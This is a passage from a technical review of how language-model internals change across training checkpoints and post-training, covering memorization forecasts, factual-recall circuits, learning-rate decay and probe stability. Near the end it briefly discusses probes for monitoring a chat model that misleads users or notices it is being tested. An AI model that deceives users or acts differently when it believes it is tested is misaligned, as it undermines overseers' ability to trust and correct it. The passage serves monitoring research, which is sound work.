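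The comparison leaves out that an engineer who intends to train the 12B model anyway gets its checkpoints for free, while a 6.9B model is an extra expense unless someone has another use for it. But a fully trained small model has processed all the text, while a checkpoint can't have memorized a document that comes later in the run unless copies of it came earlier. When Biderman and colleagues compared checkpoints with one another, they used only the first 23 million sequences, because the earliest checkpoint had been trained on only those.

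Because of an error in the analysis code, an earlier draft of the study reported much higher recall for checkpoints. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, still cites the 2023 study as showing that checkpoints predict memorization better than smaller fully trained models. In the corrected figures, the smaller fully trained models predict it better at equal compute.

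The low recall seems robust for Pythia. It was nearly the same in the models trained on deduplicated text (0.523 for the earliest 12B checkpoint). Recall from smaller models was somewhat lower when twice as many tokens had to match. No other model family was suitable for repeating the test at the time.

### Using more than a yes-or-no test

A rule that fails a sequence for one wrong token throws away a lot of information. A checkpoint that gets 31 tokens right is probably closer to memorizing the text than one that gets 5 right, yet both count as "not memorized". The rule is also fragile. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce 10–20% of the memorized sequences they sampled from the 2023 data, probably because small numerical differences between computers changed a few tokens. Such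 differences may also explain some of the disagreement between checkpoints.

Eichin and colleagues tracked the loss on each of 128 sampled sequences per model during training. Half were memorized by the end and half were not, and each half contained equal numbers of rare sequences (up to five copies in the training data) and common ones. In Pythia 1B, the loss on common memorized sequences separated from the loss on the others by step 256, and the loss on rare memorized sequences did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. At step 10,000, the model already predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized continuations.

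They then tried to classify the sequences using measurements from a single checkpoint. Besides the loss, they used the terms of a formula for how a weight update changes the loss on a sequence:

change in loss = −‖Φ‖ × ‖*u*‖ × cos(Φ, *u*)

Here *u* is one part of the update, such as the part due to a particular training text, and Φ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged over the path of the update. The length of Φ measures how sensitive the sequence's loss is to changes in the weights. The cosine is positive if *u* pushes the weights in a direction that lowers the sequence's loss, and negative if it pushes them in a direction that raises it. Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates because Pythia's developers did not publish the optimizer's internal state.

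With the loss alone, the classifier was correct for 84.4% of Pythia 1B's sequences at step 10,000, which is 7% of the way through training. Adding the other measurements raised its accuracy to 90.6% at that step, and with them it reached 96.1% by step 40,000. The added measurements helped more in Pythia 6.9B, where they raised accuracy at step 10,000 from 77.3% to 88.3%.

These results weaken the case for the pessimism of 2023, since a checkpoint at 7% of training evidently contains a good deal of information about what the model will memorize. But they don't yet give a usable forecast. Half of the sample was memorized, compared with under 2% of real training data. If the classifier's error rate were the same for memorized and unmemorized sequences, then out of 10,000 sequences from real training data it would catch 147 of the 162 memorized ones but also wrongly flag about 925 others. An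 engineer trying to rule out memorization might accept that. The harder problem is that Eichin and colleagues fitted the classifier to labels from the final model, and someone with only an early checkpoint doesn't have those labels.

Labels from a different run can work instead, at least in fine-tuning. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured each text's compressibility, its loss under the pretrained model and how much one gradient step on the text reduced that loss. They fitted a classifier to predict which texts a model memorized in one fine-tuning run, then applied it to other runs. In most cases, a memorized text had at least a 90% chance of scoring higher than an unmemorized one. The classifier also worked on kinds of text and model families that it had not been fitted to.

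This works much better on some texts than on others. For Pythia 1.4B, the top-scoring 1% of web pages contained 94.6% of the pages the model went on to memorize, but for chatbot conversations the top 1% contained only 7.2%. The early checkpoints were also much closer to the final model than they would be in pretraining, because each run was a single pass over a million short texts. Borkar and colleagues say forecasting in pretraining is still hard, and Biderman and colleagues list it as an open problem.

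### The plateau before a model recalls facts

A model that can complete "Paris is the capital of" may have memorized only that string, or it may have learned the fact and be able to use it in new sentences. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) distinguished these cases by training small transformers on invented biographies. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the models on wordings they had not used for that person in training, so repeating a memorized sentence would not help.

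Training went through three phases. The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was, such as each birthplace. Its loss then stayed flat at the lowest level it could reach from these frequencies alone. With 100 equally common birthplaces, that level would be ln 100, or about 4.6. The model started to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

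Although the loss was flat, the model's attention was changing. Earlier research on factual recall had described a circuit with roughly these steps:

1. Attention heads in an early layer gather the parts of a name at its last token.
2. MLP blocks use the combined name to look up what the model has stored about that person.
3. Attention heads in a later layer carry the requested attribute to the position where the model has to predict it.

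The model has to store a birthplace at the person's name, but an error in predicting the birthplace produces little useful correction there until the heads in the last step attend to the name. Zucchet and colleagues therefore suspected that the plateau was the time the model needed to form these attention patterns.

To test this, they trained a reference model and saved checkpoints, then trained a new model from scratch while replacing its attention patterns with those of one checkpoint. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau removed its plateau. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage, the reference model attended mainly to the words that show which attribute comes next, such as "was born in", and too little to the name.

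A researcher examining an early checkpoint could find an attention pattern that helps the model guess a plausible city but hinders it from learning the right one. Pythia's early preference for the wrong name was similarly misleading. A checkpoint from the plateau would also give the wrong impression of the model's errors, because the model gave confident wrong answers about unfamiliar people only once it began to learn facts.

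The length of the plateau also depended on the data. The model left the plateau sooner when some people appeared more often than others, provided the imbalance wasn't extreme. Training first on a small group of people and then on everyone increased the knowledge in the final model. The models had about 44 million parameters and were trained only on biographies, so the timings don't transfer to ordinary pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues speculate that similar plateaus exist there but are hidden when the loss is averaged over many skills.

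### Heads and MLP blocks in OLMo-7B

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested a full-sized language model, OLMo-7B, on 160 well-known facts, such as the capital of Canada and the director of *The Godfather*. It used 40 checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 200,000, plus the final model at about step 652,000. The model first got 80% of the facts about places, languages and sports right at step 25,000, or 4% of the way through training. It reached 80% on facts whose answer is a person's name at step 70,000, or 11% of the way through.

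To see which components were involved, they traced each prediction backwards through the network and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then sorted these components by how widely each one contributed. General components helped predict tokens throughout the sentences. Others contributed mainly to the subjects and answers, to the answers for one relation (such as countries and their capitals), or only to the answer for one fact.

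| Attention heads, out of 1,024 | Step 5,000 | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 |
| Specific to one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Specific to one fact | 11 | 99 |
| All active heads | 113 | 423 |

The general heads overlapped strongly with the final model's general heads throughout training. The fact-specific heads changed most. Even at the last checkpoint before the final model, their Jaccard overlap with the final set was only 0.2. That checkpoint was step 200,000, with more than two-thirds of the run still to come, so the remaining changes did not necessarily happen near the end of training. A head could also qualify as fact-specific based on a single answer token, so some of the turnover probably comes from contributions close to the threshold.

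The 32 MLP blocks, which Hakimi and colleagues call feed-forward networks, were steadier. Most were general from early on. Many took on a relation-specific role around steps 35,000 to 40,000, but blocks that specialized usually became general again.

Hakimi and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this stability. They used different thresholds for the two kinds of component. To count as general, a head had to contribute at more than 10% of the relevant positions and an MLP block at more than 90%. Each block also contains thousands of neurons, so training could replace most of the facts stored in a block without changing how often the block contributes. The study is therefore evidence that MLP blocks keep their broad role, but not that they keep the same facts.

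An early finding about where a model stores memorized text held for the final model. Eichin and colleagues scored Pythia 1B's weights by how much they helped it learn the memorized sequences, then set the highest-scoring weights to zero in the final model. Zeroing weights chosen by their scores from as early as step 2,000 stopped the final model from repeating nearly all of the sequences. With scores from later in training, zeroing about a tenth as many weights had the same effect and raised the loss on other text only modestly.

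Most of these weights were in attention layers. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single head was enough. Eichin and colleagues think a mechanism shared by many memorized texts forms in the first attention layer during the first 10,000 steps. If so, a researcher could learn early how a model retrieves memorized text, but not which texts it will have stored by the end of training.

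### Why facts carry over less well than grammar

The simplest reason is that an early checkpoint may not have been trained on the fact yet. If copies of a document are scattered at random through the training data, a document with one copy has a 2% chance of appearing in the first 2% of training. With ten copies, the chance that at least one appears is 18%, and with a hundred it is 87%. By contrast, subject-verb agreement is so common in text that every checkpoint has been trained on many examples of it.

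Researchers took longer to settle whether the order of the training data affects memorization. In the paper that introduced Pythia, Biderman and colleagues found memorized sequences spread evenly through the training data, although they had expected models to memorize late text more often. The 2023 forecasts relied on this result because it implied that an engineer could move sensitive text to the start of a run and check early whether the model had memorized it, without making the final model more or less likely to do so.

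Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, reached a different answer with a more sensitive measure. They compared how much a model improved on a batch of text after training on it with how much it improved over the same period on text it never saw. If the average log-probability of the training texts rises by 30 and that of the unseen texts by 20, training on them had an effect of 10. In Pythia, every batch had an effect at first, but many of these effects had faded by the end of the first pass through the data. The effect was strongest for the last batches. A finished model keeps a detectable record of the order of its training data, according to *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025).

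*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the effect of order by experiment. The researchers inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of 1-billion-parameter models, up to 256 times each. The final model had not memorized the insertions when they all came in the first quarter of training. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorized more than when they were spread over the whole run. So moving sensitive text to the start, as the 2023 study suggested, changes the result the engineer is trying to predict.

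The forgetting seems to conflict with the high precision in the 2023 table, where 92% of the sequences that the 12B model had memorized at 16% of training were still memorized at the end. The results probably differ because most text memorized in ordinary pretraining has many copies, which keep reinforcing it, while the insertions in *Hubble* stopped. Eichin and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. Updates from other training text tended to weaken the memorization of common sequences, which therefore needed repetition to last. The rare sequences that the model memorized were mostly in directions that other updates didn't affect. An engineer who finds a memorized text early should therefore check whether the remaining training data contains more copies of it.

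Facts fade in a similar way. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each encounter with a fact raises the probability a model gives it, and that the gain then shrinks as a power law in the number of further training steps. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a finished model on facts about new people, it forgot much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed. A small single-MLP network with no attention forgot in much the same way, which suggests that new facts overwrite old ones in the MLP blocks.

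This is compatible with the steady MLP blocks in OLMo-7B, because a model can keep using a block for recall while the facts in it change. But attention isn't always the stable part. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) followed factual-recall circuits while a model was trained further on text similar to its original data. The most important connections kept changing from one pass to the next, and the circuits' performance rose and fell as they changed.

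Models can also relearn text they have forgotten. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that models forgot some email addresses, then reproduced them at later checkpoints after training on text that shared short strings of tokens with those addresses. So a model's failure to reproduce an address at one checkpoint is weak evidence about the next checkpoint, and even weaker evidence about the final model.

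Averages are much easier to forecast than individual texts. Lesci and colleagues found that the overall pattern of learning and forgetting in Pythia 410M closely resembled that in the 12B model, although the 410M model had memorized only 40% of the particular sequences that the 12B model had. Even the average depends on the length of the training run. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts the same number of times into runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models from the longer runs memorized less. A developer who keeps every copy of a sensitive document in a shortened trial run will therefore tend to overestimate how much of it the full model memorizes.

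## The last stages of training: learning-rate decay, new data mixes and post-training

Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, whose developers used one text collection throughout training. Developers of newer models switch to different data and lower the learning rate near the end of pretraining, then train the model further on conversations and with rewards. A finding from partway through training is useful for a released model only if it holds through all of these changes.

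### From a mid-run checkpoint to a released model

Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) documents the stages for a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Stage | Tokens | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, stage 1 | 8 trillion | 85% web text, 12% code, 3% math |
| Pretraining, stage 2 | 2 trillion | 75% web text, 15% code, 10% math, with better code and math sources |
| Pretraining, stage 3 | 1.1 trillion | 63% web text, 24% code, 13% math, including instruction and reasoning data |
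| Long-context training | 100 billion | longer sequences, with extra code, math and reasoning |
| Reasoning training | 140 billion | worked reasoning written by other models |
| Instruction tuning | about 8 billion | example conversations |
| Preference tuning | not reported | pairs of better and worse answers |

In instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the answers in example conversations. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours those that earn a high score. SmolLM3's recipe does not include reinforcement learning.

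The share of tokens completed is a poor guide to how much of a given subject a model has seen. At 5 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 was 45% of the way through pretraining but had processed only about a quarter of its math training data. A researcher studying arithmetic at that point would have a model with most of its math training still to come.

The learning rate stayed at its peak through stages 1 and 2, then fell linearly to zero over the last 10% of steps, which is almost exactly stage 3. Comparing the checkpoints before and after stage 3 therefore can't separate the effect of smaller updates from the effect of new data.

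The released chat model is a merge of several checkpoints rather than the last checkpoint of any run. Reasoning training had made the model worse at long documents, so Hugging Face averaged the weights of several preference-tuned checkpoints, then mixed that average with an earlier checkpoint that handled long documents well, in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1. All these checkpoints descend from the same pretraining run, so a given attention head has the same position in each one's weight arrays. But no training step produced the head's merged weights, so it may not work as it did in either of the models that were mixed.

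### What learning-rate decay changes

While the learning rate is high, each update tends to overshoot, and the weights keep bouncing around the values that would give the lowest loss. Smaller updates let the weights settle, which can raise benchmark scores quickly. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) documents this for a model with 8 billion parameters. The developers copied the model at three points in the main run and decayed the learning rate in each copy, finishing at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores rose rapidly in each copy once decay began. They rose sharply again when decay started in the second phase of training, after about 10 trillion tokens, especially on a set of math word problems and a set of hard reasoning tasks.

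A mid-run checkpoint can therefore look less capable than it would after a short decay. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured how much the loss fell in small models when the learning rate was decayed over the last 20% of tokens. The improvement varied with model size, training length, learning rate and batch size, so researchers can't correct for the missing decay by subtracting a fixed amount from a checkpoint's loss.

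The branches in LLM-jp-4 suggest a better way to study a mechanism found partway through training. A researcher able to continue training could copy the checkpoint, decay the learning rate in the copy without changing the data, and then look for the circuit in both versions. Any difference would come from the decay and the small amount of extra training. The main run, however, continued from the undecayed weights, so the copies that finished at 2.1 and 4.2 trillion tokens are not ancestors of the final model, and anyone tracing an attention head through training has to leave them out.

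### The effective rank of a model's activations

Some late changes affect the overall shape of a model's activations rather than one circuit. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations make use of. They took the last layer's activations at the final token of many texts and calculated the effective rank:

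effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the activations' variance along direction *i*. If four directions each account for a quarter of the variance, the effective rank is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, the effective rank is about 2.6, even though the activations still vary in four directions.

In Pythia and OLMo-2, the effective rank went through three phases while the loss fell almost steadily:

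1. During the learning rate's initial rise, the activations collapsed onto a few directions, and the models wrote repetitive text that had little to do with the prompt.
2. The effective rank then grew two- or threefold. The models' predictions came to resemble those of a simple model that counts short word sequences in the training data.
3. Finally, the variance became concentrated in fewer directions again. That resemblance levelled off or fell slightly, and most of the improvement on a test of factual questions came in this phase.

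The rank may expand again after the third phase, in which it contracts. In OLMo-2 7B, it expanded and contracted again later in training. Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model and found that the contraction disappeared when all tokens were equally common or when the model had as many dimensions as tokens. They describe their findings on language models as mainly correlational, so we can't yet conclude that contraction causes better answers.

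Directions that account for a large share of the variance also don't necessarily matter for a task. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia 1B's activations, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions rose from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about the level of guessing. An early finding that covers only the few directions with the most variance could therefore hold to the end of training but explain very little of what the model does.

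Learning-rate decay affects the effective rank too. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), models whose learning rate stopped at a higher final value had a higher loss and a lower effective rank than models whose learning rate decayed fully. This is compatible with the late contraction that Li and colleagues found, because they compared points in a long run rather than final learning rates. A change in rank between a mid-run checkpoint and a decayed one therefore has at least two possible causes. The average similarity between activations, another geometric measure, showed no consistent trend as the final learning rate changed.

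### Small models that get worse late in training

More pretraining usually improves a model, but the smaller Pythia models pass their best point before the end. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on text from their own training collection. In models with up to 410 million parameters, it rose late in training. The decline also appears in Pythia 160M's benchmark results:

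| Test | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 40.3% | 38.0% |
| Choice of story ending (StoryCloze) | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 79.6% | 73.4% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 30.5 | 33.4 |

Godey and colleagues attribute the decline to the network's last step, which computes the logits as *W***h**. Here *W* is the output matrix and **h**, the final hidden state, is a list of *d* numbers, so the logits can vary in at most *d* independent ways across inputs. Pythia 160M has a *d* of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If the true next-token probabilities vary in many more than 768 independent ways, the model can't represent all of that variation.

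To test how much this matters, they froze several larger models and trained new output matrices of limited rank for them. Performance began to worsen noticeably when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also tracked the original output matrices through training. In the small models, the matrix's strength first spread increasingly evenly over the available directions, then abruptly became concentrated in a few at roughly the same time as their performance dropped. In the models with 160 million parameters or fewer, the last layer's activations also came to point in similar directions.

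The rank experiment shows that a narrow output matrix limits performance, but it doesn't show why the models get worse instead of levelling off. The evidence for the cause of that decline is the coincidence in timing.

The decline may also explain some of the late turnover in Pythia 160M's circuits, such as the loss of its main successor head, and similar turnover may not occur in a larger model. But the decline can't explain every late loss, because accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell in both Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, and Godey and colleagues did not find late saturation in Pythia 1B.

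A fully trained small model is not always a better stand-in for a large one than the same model stopped earlier. Godey and colleagues fitted a scaling curve to the larger Pythia models and extended it to the smaller ones. The small models' final checkpoints did about 8% worse than the curve predicts, and their best checkpoints did about 4% worse, even though the best ones had not finished their learning-rate decay. Plotting the loss on a fixed sample of text takes little compute and can show whether a small model has passed its best point.

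### Similarity scores that mislead

Researchers often compare checkpoints by measuring how similar their activations are to each other, or how similar each checkpoint's activations are across related inputs. Both measures become unreliable when most activations point in nearly the same direction, which is called anisotropy. Suppose two activations share a component of length 10 and each also has its own component of length 1, with all three components at right angles. The cosine similarity of the two activations is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the similarity of their individual components is 0.

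*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found similarities of this size between random tokens in several model families. It tests four measures of how similarly a multilingual model represents different languages. One measure keeps only the directions that hold 98% of the variance, fits a cluster to each language in that subspace, and counts the tokens that fit another language's cluster better than their own.

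SmolLM3 still distinguished languages in layers where high scores on this measure suggested they were thoroughly mixed. In those layers, a probe identified the language with 96–99% accuracy from the low-variance directions that the measure discards, but only at chance level from the directions it retains. In the layer where the measure peaked, two of the 2,048 directions held 98% of the variance.

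The same problem arises in dating changes during training, because when and how abruptly a change appears can depend heavily on the measure used. In a BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters, the cluster measure jumped from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000, which looks like a phase change. A measure based on each token's nearest neighbours rose more gradually over the same period. The other two measures already showed substantial similarity at the earliest checkpoints, even in the smallest BLOOM model, where the cluster measure never rose much.

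In SmolLM3, the cluster measure was already high at the first checkpoint tested, less than 1% of the way through pretraining. During stage 3, the band of layers with high scores grew from 22 to 30 of the model's 36. Holmström and colleagues link this growth to the reasoning data in that stage, but the learning rate was falling at the same time, so the data may not be the cause.

Subtracting what all activations have in common reduces the problem. The feature-formation score in the section on features makes a similar correction by comparing the similarity of a feature's tokens with that of random tokens. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting any similarity score together with the average similarity of random activations and the number of directions that hold most of the variance.

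Holmström and colleagues also found a more basic fault in the public data. The 40 BLOOM checkpoints they collected included five pairs of exact duplicates. In the 7.1-billion-parameter model, for example, the files labelled step 100,000 and step 200,000 were identical, so any circuit or feature would appear unchanged over those 100,000 steps. They could not tell which label in a pair was right, so they excluded both files. None of the duplicates came from the 1.1-billion-parameter model. Comparing the files' checksums before starting takes minutes and would catch this error.

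### Why a longer-trained model may change more in fine-tuning

A base model is one that has been pretrained but not post-trained. Fine-tuning teaches it new behaviour but usually makes it lose some of its general ability. Earlier research found that models pretrained for longer can lose more, sometimes so much that a better base model performs worse after fine-tuning than one pretrained for less time. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute this to learning-rate decay.

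Their explanation depends on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the trained weights. Suppose moving one weight a distance *u* from its best value raises the loss by *su*²/2, where *s* is the sharpness. The gradient is *su*, so an update with learning rate η changes the distance from *u* to (1 − η*s*)*u*. If η*s* is greater than 2, the distance grows with every update, and training can't settle there. A high learning rate therefore keeps the weights out of sharp regions. When the rate falls to a tenth of its peak, the maximum stable sharpness rises tenfold.

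Fine-tuning then starts from a sharper region, where updates of a given size disturb the model more. Rofin and colleagues note that there is no definitive proof that language models follow this simple rule, because their training uses random batches and an optimizer that adapts to the curvature. But other studies have found that sharpness rises when the learning rate falls in pretraining.

To measure what fine-tuning does to a model's activations, they took the *k* main directions in which a layer's activations vary, before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the mean principal angle:

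mean angle = (1/*k*) Σᵢ arccos σᵢ(*Q*₁*Q*₂ᵀ)

The rows of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ are the two sets of directions, and σᵢ is the *i*th singular value of their product. If the two sets span the same space, every σᵢ is 1 and the mean angle is zero. For a single direction that turned by 30 degrees, the mean angle would be 0.52 radians.

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 billion parameters on conversations, using a range of learning rates. Among models that reached the same fine-tuning loss, those trained at higher rates had rotated further from the base model and did worse on six tests of general ability. Larger steps cause more rotation for the same reduction in loss, because doubling the step size roughly doubles the rotation but less than doubles the reduction in loss. For example, if a small step lowers the loss by 1 unit and a double step lowers it by 1.5, a reduction of 3 takes three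 small steps or two double steps, and the double steps cause a third more rotation.

The fine-tuning learning rate therefore helps in judging the risk that a finding from a base model won't hold in the chat model, though developers seldom use it that way. Researchers who fine-tune a mid-run checkpoint to preview, with less compute, the effects of fine-tuning the finished model may also underestimate how much the finished model's internals will change, because the mid-run checkpoint hasn't been through learning-rate decay.

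Li and colleagues saw a related pattern when they fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints fitted those conversations better, but their loss on a second set stopped improving or rose.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change the geometry in opposite directions

Post-training procedures don't all have the same effect. Li and colleagues tracked the effective rank through the post-training of Tülu 3.1, a chat model built on Llama 3.1 8B. It rose throughout instruction tuning and preference tuning, then fell throughout reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program could check, such as math problems.

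The fall coincided with less varied answers. Li and colleagues counted a competition problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts was correct. With 16 attempts per problem, the model solved more problems after 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning than before them, but with 256 attempts it solved fewer.

Success within 256 attempts depends more on rare solutions than success within 16 does. If only 2 of a model's 512 answers to a problem are right, 16 attempts drawn from those answers have a 6% chance of including a correct one, while 256 attempts have a 75% chance. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems it could often solve but less likely to find the rare solutions. A mechanism behind one of those solutions might still be present but inactive, or training might have dismantled it. The effective rank can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher would have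 to look for the mechanism in the final model.

Holmström and colleagues found that the size of instruction tuning's effect depends on the base model. In the smallest BLOOM model, a cluster-based measure of language mixing rose from 0.21 to 0.84, and a more reliable neighbour-based measure rose from 0.25 to 0.37. In SmolLM3 and the Qwen3 models, neither measure changed by more than about 0.03. A finding about how languages mix in the base model would therefore have stayed roughly right after instruction tuning for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, but would have become very inaccurate for the smallest BLOOM model.

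### A circuit that fine-tuning kept and extended

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed evidence that a mechanism can carry over to a fine-tuned model, in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking with prompts that list seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q, ...") and end with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with *apple*.

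In the base model Llama-7B, 72 attention heads in four groups carry out the task:

1. Where the list mentions Box F, one group of heads collects information about that part of the list.
2. At the second mention of Box F, another group brings this information forward.
3. At the last word, a third group picks it up and passes it on.
4. The final group uses it to attend to *apple* and copies the word to the output.

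The heads mainly pass along the position of the right object in the list, rather than its name or the label of its box.

Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads, without any adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. They replaced the output of every other head with its average and left the MLP blocks in place:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Share kept |
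|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, with all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got almost nothing right. In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the 72 heads alone did better than the whole original Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had improved the existing circuit and not just added to it.

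To find out what had improved, the team copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the same parts of Llama-7B. This raised Llama-7B's performance, and much of the gain came from better information about the object's position. Fine-tuning had made one step of the existing algorithm more accurate without changing the algorithm itself.

Fine-tuning changed the set of heads more than it changed the algorithm. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. So at most 41% of the fine-tuned circuit's heads were in the base model's circuit, though those heads account for almost nine-tenths of the accuracy. Someone who wanted to switch off entity tracking in Goat-7B would need to test whether removing the original 72 heads is enough or whether the other hundred or so compensate.

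Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that random heads are a fairly weak comparison. They searched for circuits for six tasks in five models and found that circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56. Removing one task's circuit hurt performance on another task about as much as removing that other task's own circuit. An overlap of 0.56 between a base model's circuit and a chat model's circuit for the same task would therefore be no evidence that post-training had preserved anything specific to the task.

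This objection applies less to Prakash and colleagues' result, because the shared parts of Li and Subramani's circuits were mostly MLP blocks, and the entity-tracking circuit contains only attention heads. A stronger test would still compare the 72 heads with an equally large circuit for another task.

Li and Subramani also found that two search methods, applied to the same task in the same model, gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23. A researcher who used one method on the base model and the other on the chat model could mistake the difference between methods for an effect of post-training.

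### Dictionaries, probes and steering directions

Probes, feature dictionaries and steering all rely on directions in a model's activations. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it more polite. All three methods can fail if fine-tuning changes a feature's direction, as pretraining often does.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, separate this failure from a more serious one. They describe each feature by a vector **φ**ᵢ, whose length is the feature's strength, and measure how much of the layer's space it has to itself:

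*C*ᵢ = (**φ**ᵢ · **φ**ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (**φ**ᵢ · **φ**ⱼ)²

If a feature is at right angles to all the others, *C*ᵢ is 1. If a feature of length 1 overlaps with only one other feature, also of length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.5, *C*ᵢ is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, and reading the first feature also picks up some of the second.

Further training can rotate a feature's direction without reducing *C*ᵢ. An old probe then reads the wrong direction, but refitting it restores its accuracy. If training instead rotates the feature towards other features or shrinks it, *C*ᵢ falls, and no linear probe can read it as cleanly as before. A researcher whose base-model probe fails on a chat model can distinguish these cases by fitting a new probe to the chat model's activations. If the new probe works, the feature is still present but its direction has changed.

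Tests on language models suggest that fine-tuning often shifts features only a little, but not always. Rofin and colleagues tracked features in Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders and found that, as with the mean angle, features drifted further when the fine-tuning learning rate was higher. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model is therefore more likely to work on a chat model if its developers fine-tuned it at a low learning rate.

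Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned 21 base models on five tasks each and measured language mixing again. The neighbour-based score changed by a median of only 0.021, but by more than 0.1 in 14 of the 105 cases.

Prakash and colleagues copied activations from fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, and the base model could use them, so the models must have encoded the relevant information in compatible ways. This is indirect evidence that a steering vector from one model can work in another. But copying replaces a component's whole output with one that a model computed, whereas steering adds a single vector at a strength the researcher chooses. A rotation of the representations between models could make that vector miss its target while hardly affecting copying.

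Refusal, deception and awareness of being tested are harder cases than entity tracking. Llama-7B could already track objects before fine-tuning, so there was a circuit to preserve. But a base model continues text, and post-training teaches it to act as an assistant that declines some requests. In SmolLM3, for example, the markers that switch extended reasoning on and off belong to the chat format introduced in post-training, so a probe for the reasoning mode would have had nothing to detect at a mid-run checkpoint.

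A feature can also keep its meaning while the model starts to use it differently. A base model may represent deception when it continues a story about a liar, and a probe fitted to such stories might work just as well on them after post-training. But that wouldn't show that the probe responds when the chat model itself misleads a user. Similarly, a probe that recognizes descriptions of exams or safety tests may not respond when the model treats the current conversation as a test.

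Masip and colleagues' analysis also gives a reason to expect post-training to change these features. In their simplified model, features that never appear in the new training data change only through a general shrinking of the weights. Training changes a feature most when it is active in the new data but counts towards a different output than before. Requests for dangerous help fit that description, because the likely continuation might be an answer during pretraining but is a refusal during post-training. They tested the framework on a toy network and an image classifier, so for language models this is still a prediction.

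A researcher who wants to monitor such behaviour should therefore fit and test the probe on the released model, using examples in which that model refuses, misleads or remarks that it is being tested. The base model can still supply directions to try first. If the developer later runs another round of reinforcement learning, the researcher has to repeat the test, because the good results after instruction tuning came from a model whose activations were still spreading out rather than contracting.

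## Separately trained copies: what a cheap short run can show

The fine-tuned models in the previous section started from Llama-7B's weights, so researchers could look for the same 72 heads in all of them. A short-run copy is instead trained from scratch. If its circuit differs from the full model's, the difference could come from the shorter run, the random seed, the learning-rate schedule or, if the researcher also made the copy smaller, its size.

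### Separating the sources of error

Each source needs its own comparison:

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| One model, with the circuit search repeated | the search only |
| Two full runs with the same data order | starting weights |
| Two full runs with the same starting weights | data order |
| A short-run copy and a checkpoint with the same seed and token count | learning-rate schedule |
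| An early checkpoint and the final one from the same run | data seen and learning rate |
| Two full runs of different sizes | size and starting weights |

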